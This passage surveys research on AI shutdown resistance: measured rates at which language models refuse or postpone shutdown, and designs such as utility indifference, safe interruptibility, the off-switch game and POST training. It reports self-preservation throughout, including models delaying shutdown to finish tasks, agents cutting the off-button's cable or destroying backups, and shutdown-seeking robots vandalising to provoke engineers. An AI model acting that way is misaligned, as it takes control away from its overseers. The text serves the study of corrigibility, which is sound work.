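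An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%. A team at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely when the instructions explained how to comply. They also stopped when they learned that a more capable system would replace them, although an agent that valued its own survival would have had more reason to resist.

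In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models in more varied situations. They took 50 tasks from each of two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 recorded sessions with real developers. They inserted six kinds of shutdown request at ten points in each task and session, for 63,000 tests in all. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developer sessions. Failing to comply included postponing the shutdown, refusing it or carrying on with the task.

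In smaller tests, Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check. They also placed unauthorised stop requests in the data of some Terminal-Bench tasks, where the right response was to keep working.

| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Wrongly stopped for an unauthorised request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
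| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of the apparent resistance without a signature check may therefore be caution about who sent the request. Fable 5 ignored 23% of the genuine requests but was fooled by only one of the unauthorised ones. But doubt about the sender can't explain every case, because 61% of the responses that failed to comply in the developer sessions came after the model had confirmed the signature.

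These rates don't test the theorems directly, because they count responses from a few models rather than possible goals. Most of those models probably learned in training to follow instructions, and the low rates are evidence against treating such a model's goal as a random draw. If an agent had only nine other states to revisit, Krakovna and Kramar's formula would predict that it avoids shutdown at least 90% of the time. But the formula's assumptions probably don't hold here either, because the coding tasks probably resemble tasks the models saw in training.

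The instrumental convergence argument better explains some of the failures. A model whose goal is to finish a task has a reason to keep running until the task is done. Among responses that failed to comply, the model put the task first in 12% of cases on SWE-bench, 22% on Terminal-Bench and 26% in the developer sessions. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed a request but postponed the shutdown because it had not submitted its finished work. The reasons models give may not be the real cause, and about half of the failures on SWE-bench came with no explanation.

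Models complied most reliably when the request said that the team had cancelled the task. In the developer sessions, they failed to comply with 0.3% of these requests, compared with 2.7% of plain orders to stop. This difference is a further clue to why models fail to comply. A model that pursues only its task has little reason to continue once nobody wants the result, whereas a model with aims beyond the task would lose as much by being switched off whether or not the task had been cancelled.

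## Designs that change what shutdown is worth to the agent

An agent has a reason to resist shutdown if $V$, the value of carrying on, is higher than $D$, the value of being off, and a reason to cause shutdown if $D$ is higher. How much it will give up to avoid shutdown depends on the gap between the two values. Most proposals for agents that accept shutdown either change this gap or keep it from affecting the agent's choices.

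*Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, set the usual standard. As Thorstad summarises it, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair broken safety measures and preserves its programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. Most of the designs below aim only to make the agent willing to be turned off.

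### Utility indifference

In 2010, Stuart Armstrong proposed closing the gap with a compensating payment. The agent has a normal utility function $U_N$ and a shutdown utility function $U_S$, which rewards it for turning off cleanly. It takes an action $a$, and then someone either presses the shutdown button or doesn't. In a simple version, the agent's utility is $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S+\theta(a)$ if somebody does, where

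$$\theta(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid a,\text{no press}]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid a,\text{press}].$$

The compensating term $\theta$ makes a press worth as much to the agent, on average, as no press. The expected utility of an action is then $\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid a,\text{no press}]$, whatever the chance of a press. Suppose a warehouse robot expects 8 units of utility from delivering parcels if nobody stops it. Blocking the button would lower its expected utility from 8 to 7, so it leaves the button alone.

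But the agent can make the absence of a press evidence of good conditions by arranging when the button is pressed. Suppose a robot delivers parcels worth 10 on good days and 2 on bad days, and half of all days are good. If presses happen at random, its expected utility is 6. If it arranges for someone to press the button on every bad day, every day without a press is a good one, and its expected utility rises to 10. It would therefore give up almost 4 units of utility to get itself switched off on bad days. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. To prevent it, they calculate the compensating utility from what would have happened if something had prevented the press, which gives 6 under either arrangement.

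Even with this repair, the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button. It has no reason to put down a heavy load when it sees an engineer walking towards the button. It also has no reason to protect the button, and would cut the button's cable if the cable were slightly in its way. If it builds a new robot, it has no reason to include a working shutdown button.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

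*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) starts with the example of a robot that must cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. A button elsewhere in the room disables these requests. If designers forbid the robot to refuse requests, it detours to press the button. If they reward it for accepting requests, it loops back over the tile to trigger more of them.

Hudson's solution first gives the agent an option to refuse any request at no cost, which makes the detour a waste of time. It then replaces the agent's goal with a new one. For a base action $a$, with $i=1$ for accepting requests and $i=0$ for refusing them, the new reward is

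$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot[\,i=1\,].$$

$Q(s,a_0)$ is the value of the action under the original goal if the agent refused all requests, and $\delta$ is a small bonus for accepting them. The new discount factor is zero, so the agent considers only the reward for its current action. That reward already includes a prediction of the future, and the agent receives it before carrying out the action, so a later shutdown does not reduce that reward.

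Suppose the target is worth 10, the direct route takes four steps and the detour takes six. The discount factor is 0.9, the chance of a request on the tile is 50%, and the bonus is 0.1.

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse requests | 6.56 | 6.56 |
| Direct route, accept requests | 3.28 | 6.66 |
| Button first, refuse requests | 5.31 | 5.31 |
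| Button first, accept requests | 5.31 | 5.41 |

In Hudson's gridworld experiments, agents given standard training avoided shutdown, while agents trained with the new goal behaved as intended. However, the method does not discourage agents from blocking shutdown requests when doing so carries no penalty, so designers have to attach at least a small penalty to tampering. It also applies only to goals that place no value on the agent's own goal, which excludes Ring and Orseau's survival agent. Finally, the agent has to predict what would happen if it refused a request, but a well-behaved agent never refuses and so gets little evidence about this.

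### Learning that ignores interruptions

An agent can also learn to avoid interruptions by trial and error, without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or get more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to stop the robot if it is outside and bring it back in. The designers want the robot to learn the task as if these interruptions never happened.

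Whether it does depends on how it updates its estimates. After an action that gives reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, two standard algorithms move their estimate towards different targets:

- Q-learning uses $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, the value of the best next action.
- Sarsa uses $r+\gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the next action that the robot actually takes.

Suppose sorting earns a reward of 0.6, carrying earns 1, and going back inside earns 0. Ignore discounting, and treat an interruption as the human replacing "carry" with "go back". Q-learning values going outside at 1, because carrying is still the best action there, so the robot goes out. Sarsa averages over the actions actually taken, including those the human forced, and values going outside at 0.5, so the robot stays indoors. It has learned to avoid the human's interventions, though nobody penalised it for them. Orseau and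 Armstrong fix Sarsa by drawing the next action $a'$ in its update from the robot's own policy instead of using the action the human forced. They also show that an idealised agent like AIXI can be made safely interruptible in deterministic computable environments.

The guarantee covers what the agent learns in the long run, but the robot still needs enough uninterrupted practice. If a human stopped it every time it went outside, it would never learn that carrying gives a reward of 1. The human therefore has to leave it uninterrupted in some dangerous situations early on, and may approach interrupting it every time only gradually.

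The guarantee also depends on treating an interruption as replacing one action with another. Hudson points out that the guarantee excludes states that contain the agent or the shutdown signal. If "switched off" is one of the robot's states, and the robot receives no reward after entering it, Q-learning will learn to avoid that state, much as Pronovost and colleagues' lunar lander learned to avoid emergency stops.

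A 2017 experiment by Jan Leike and colleagues in a small gridworld fits the theory. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the agent trained with Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, allowed shutdown, while the agent trained with A2C, which learns from the results of its own policy, resisted it.

### The off-switch game

The designs so far keep the agent from counting what it loses by shutting down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) instead gives the agent a reason to leave a human in control. The robot tries to maximise the human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

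If $U$ is the action's unknown worth to the human, acting is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and switching off is worth 0. A human who knows $U$ and never errs allows the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\ \ge\ \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +3 or −2. Acting is worth 0.5 on average, while deferring is worth 1.5, because the human stops the action if it is worth −2.

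Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$ in either case. Deferring is then worth

$$\tfrac12\cdot3(1-e)-\tfrac12\cdot2e=1.5-2.5e,$$

which is better than acting only if $e$ is below 0.4. The robot's tolerance for human error also shrinks as it becomes more confident. If it gives probability $p$ to the action being worth +3, it defers only while $e$ is below $2(1-p)/(2+p)$, provided that acting still looks better than switching off.

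| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Highest error rate at which it defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 2.5 | 2.7 | 6.9% |
| 99% | 2.95 | 2.97 | 0.7% |
| 100% | 3 | 3 | 0% |

A robot that is 99% sure will therefore overrule a human who errs once in a hundred decisions. That is the right choice if its confidence is justified, but a wrongly confident robot will ignore the person who could correct it. As Hudson notes, the result also assumes that the robot is already trying to maximise the human's utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee. Sven Neth adds in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) that an agent might not value learning, or might not be certain that it will learn what people prefer.

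The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that even a robot helping a perfectly rational human sometimes avoids shutdown when both play optimally.

For example, the robot might see one fact about an action while an engineer sees another. Neither can tell the other what they see, and all four combinations are equally likely.

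| | Engineer's fact is good (+3) | Engineer's fact is bad (−3) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's fact is good (+4) | 7 | 1 |
| Robot's fact is bad (−2) | 1 | −5 |

An engineer who sees a bad fact will stop the action, because on average it would do harm. But if the robot's own fact is good, the action is worth taking whatever the engineer sees, so acting at once is worth 4 and deferring only 3.5. If the robot's fact is bad, deferring is best. Acting on a good fact and deferring on a bad one earns the team 2.25 on average, compared with 2 if the robot always deferred. However, an outsider would see a robot that acts without asking half the time, and could not tell it from one with bad aims.

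Garber and colleagues found that more communication between the human and the robot never lowers the expected payoff of their best joint policy, but that a limited amount can make the robot defer less often.

### Having no preference about how long to run

Utility indifference has to balance shutdown against continued operation exactly. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) describes this as a knife edge. If an agent is indifferent between a short run and a long one, slightly improving the long run will usually make the agent prefer it and perhaps resist shutdown, while slightly improving the short run may lead the agent to seek shutdown. Two theorems, one from *Corrigibility* and one by Thornley, make this precise for agents with complete preferences, which roughly means that any slight improvement to one option breaks a tie.

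Thornley therefore proposes agents whose preferences are incomplete. His example is a person who picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chips over plain mint. Giving each flavour a single numerical value can't describe these choices, because pistachio would have to equal both mint flavours, which have different values.

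In the proposal, the agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is the agent's whole run up to shutdown. Preferences are defined only by behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it always picks it, and lacks a preference if it picks at random.

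An agent in the real world chooses between risky options, not between fixed trajectories. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions lead to a rule for these choices. If options $X$ and $Y$ both give some chance to each length in a finite set $L$ and to no others, the agent chooses $X$ when

$$\sum_{l\in L}\big[u_l(X)-u_l(Y)\big]>0,$$

where $u_l(X)$ is the expected utility of $X$ if the run has length $l$. The probabilities of the different lengths do not appear, so the agent gains nothing by changing them.

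For example, an AI system writing a legal brief has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with a brief scoring 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, with a brief scoring 9. It could spend time writing a script that raises the chance of a late shutdown to 75%, but the scores would then fall to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an agent that maximises expected score would write it. The POST-agent compares the unweighted sums, $3+9=12$ without the script and $1+7=8$ with it, so it doesn't write the script.

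Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses randomly between lengths is unlikely to also resist shutdown at random. Resisting usually requires the agent to give something up, and they compare an agent that did so to a person who decides something by flipping a coin and then pays to bias the coin. They expect training to remove such wasteful behaviour, though they call their arguments somewhat speculative.

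Another worry is that someone could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences through a series of trades that leaves it paying for something it could have had for free. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider sticking to the plan irrational, but Thornley thinks all that matters is whether designers can build an agent that does it.

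### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley and colleagues train for POST with a reward called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent repeats the same task many times without being able to remember its earlier attempts. In attempt $i$, the reward is

$$\lambda^{\,n-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $c$ is the agent's score, $m$ is the best possible score for the length it chose, $k$ is the number of available lengths, and $n$ is how often it has already chosen this one. Because $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1, the agent gets less reward for choosing a length it has overused.

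With $\lambda=0.9$, two lengths and 32 attempts, an agent that performs perfectly but always picks the same length earns a total reward of about 15.9. If it instead picks between the lengths at random with equal probability, it earns about 32.7. Strict alternation would earn slightly more, but an agent without memory cannot alternate. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy picks each length equally often and gets the highest possible score for whichever length it picks.

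Their 2024 experiments trained simple agents to collect coins in gridworlds, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. Agents trained with an ordinary reward learned to press the button nearly always, while agents trained with the DReST reward pressed it about half the time. Both kinds of agent collected coins effectively for the episode length they chose.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 with new designs. They measured neutrality, on a scale from 0 to 1 when there are two possible run lengths, and usefulness, the share of coins an agent collected out of those available for the length of its run. In the paper's current version, the ordinary agents score 0 for neutrality and 0.64 to 0.67 for usefulness, depending on the algorithm. The DReST agents score about 0.75 for neutrality and 0.74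 for usefulness. The researchers suggest that random choice kept the DReST agents from fitting the training worlds too closely.

The results for language models changed during 2026. An earlier version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported that DReST roughly halved the probability that two models would give something up to influence their shutdown, from 62% to 30% in one and from 42% to 23% in the other. In October, the researchers announced that the order of the answer options had partly caused some of the earlier results. They repeated the experiments with four different models, three of them larger than the earlier two. This time they shuffled the options and let the models reason before answering.

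The training questions let the models choose a shutdown time directly. The main test used 500 questions like the one about the legal brief, where influencing shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score for each length. In another 300 questions, the gain in expected score was small. The table gives the share of answers that influenced shutdown.

| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, DReST | Small gain, ordinary reward | Small gain, DReST |
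|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

A fully neutral agent would score 0% on both tests. All four models moved closer to 0%, but on the main test they still usually gave something up to run longer, even though they had largely learned to choose at random in questions like those they trained on. Thornley proves that POST leads to neutrality for an idealised agent, but in these models it did so only partially.

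The drop might also reflect a general increase in randomness, but randomness alone would not cause two of the models to fall below 50% on the small-gain test, as they did. DReST models still chose to influence shutdown in 95% to 100% of answers when this improved the score for at least one length and lowered it for neither. But all of these were written questions, and none of the models had a real chance to resist shutdown.

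Thorstad objects that a POST-agent can perform badly because it does its best for each possible length of run but ignores its power to change the length. He compares it to someone who doesn't pay taxes because they would be better off not paying whether or not they go to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely. In the gridworlds, the agent presses the delay button only half the time however many coins the extra steps would bring, so there is no limit to how many coins it might miss. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one. They chose it because an agent that maximised total coins would have to prefer longer runs, and might then resist shutdown.

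Hudson objects that the agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. Suppose the command succeeds 99.9% of the time. One plan yields 10 parcels either way, and another yields 9 if the command succeeds and 12 if it fails. If the agent weights the two trajectory lengths equally, it chooses the second plan, because 9 + 12 is more than 10 + 10, although that plan's expected yield is only about 9. Designers can weight the lengths unequally, but those weights stay fixed when a command changes the odds.

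POST also doesn't stop an agent from creating other agents that resist shutdown. One of the researchers concedes this in a reply published with *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, but adds that exact copies of the agent would also be neutral, and that a neutral agent would not give anything up to hide what it was doing, so people would probably notice.

### Agents that want to be switched off

If no design can keep $V$ and $D$ equal, a designer could deliberately make $D$ larger. Martin and colleagues suggest this as a tripwire, a safeguard that shuts down an AI system when it becomes dangerously capable. An agent whose rewards are all negative will take any action it knows is immediately fatal. It may have no such action while it is weak, but once it is capable enough to destroy itself, it does so instead of improving itself further.

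Ordinary tripwires need a condition that someone must specify and enforce, and a clever agent may find a way around it. In the proposal by Martin and colleagues, the agent would instead shut itself down because doing so serves its own goal. They call the proposal tentative and admit that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk. Giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design problem.

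The risk formula shows some of the dangers. With a reward of −1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, living forever is worth −10 and permanent shutdown is worth 0. An agent that needs three steps to reach its off switch expects −2.71, so the tripwire gives a weak agent a strong reason to acquire whatever skills or access those steps require. If engineers switch the agent back on after one step and leave it running, shutdown is worth −9. The agent would give up almost 9 units of reward to prevent the restart, perhaps by destroying its backups or harming the engineers.

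*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that an agent of this kind will also shut down immediately if it can, so it does no work when the switch is within reach. In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson propose making such agents useful by giving an AI shutdown as its only final goal and arranging for it to reach that goal by doing useful work. They argue that this avoids some of the dangers of instrumental convergence and creates tripwires for dangerous abilities, since an AI that can break out of its restrictions would use that ability to turn itself off.

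The main objection, which goes back to *Corrigibility*, is that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down. Thornley and colleagues point out that it could do this by behaving badly on purpose. Suppose a robot receives a single reward of 10 when it is shut down, with a discount factor of 0.9. If it makes deliveries, its engineers will switch it off after five steps, so the reward is worth 5.9. If it starts smashing shelves instead, they will switch it off after two steps, which raises the value to 8.1.

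The engineers could respond to vandalism with a temporary pause that does not count as shutdown. But a pause delays the robot's reward, so the robot has a reason to resist it. This problem would disappear if the robot did not count paused time, as with the eternal agents described earlier.

Goldstein and Robinson think designers can overcome the manipulation problem. It helps their case that a robot making threats in order to be shut down wants something people can grant immediately and easily, unlike a robot that wants money or power. But the robot works only because its designers withhold shutdown. The more work they demand, the more it gains by finding another way to be shut down, and the quickest way for a capable robot may not be the safest for people nearby.

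David Dalrymple's 2022 proposal for a shutdown timer is a milder design, in which the agent's utility function covers only a limited period, after which the agent prefers to be off. A robot whose utility function counts only deliveries made before midnight has no reason to resist shutdown the next day. It still has the usual reason to resist shutdown at noon, and no reason to care about damage that appears after midnight.
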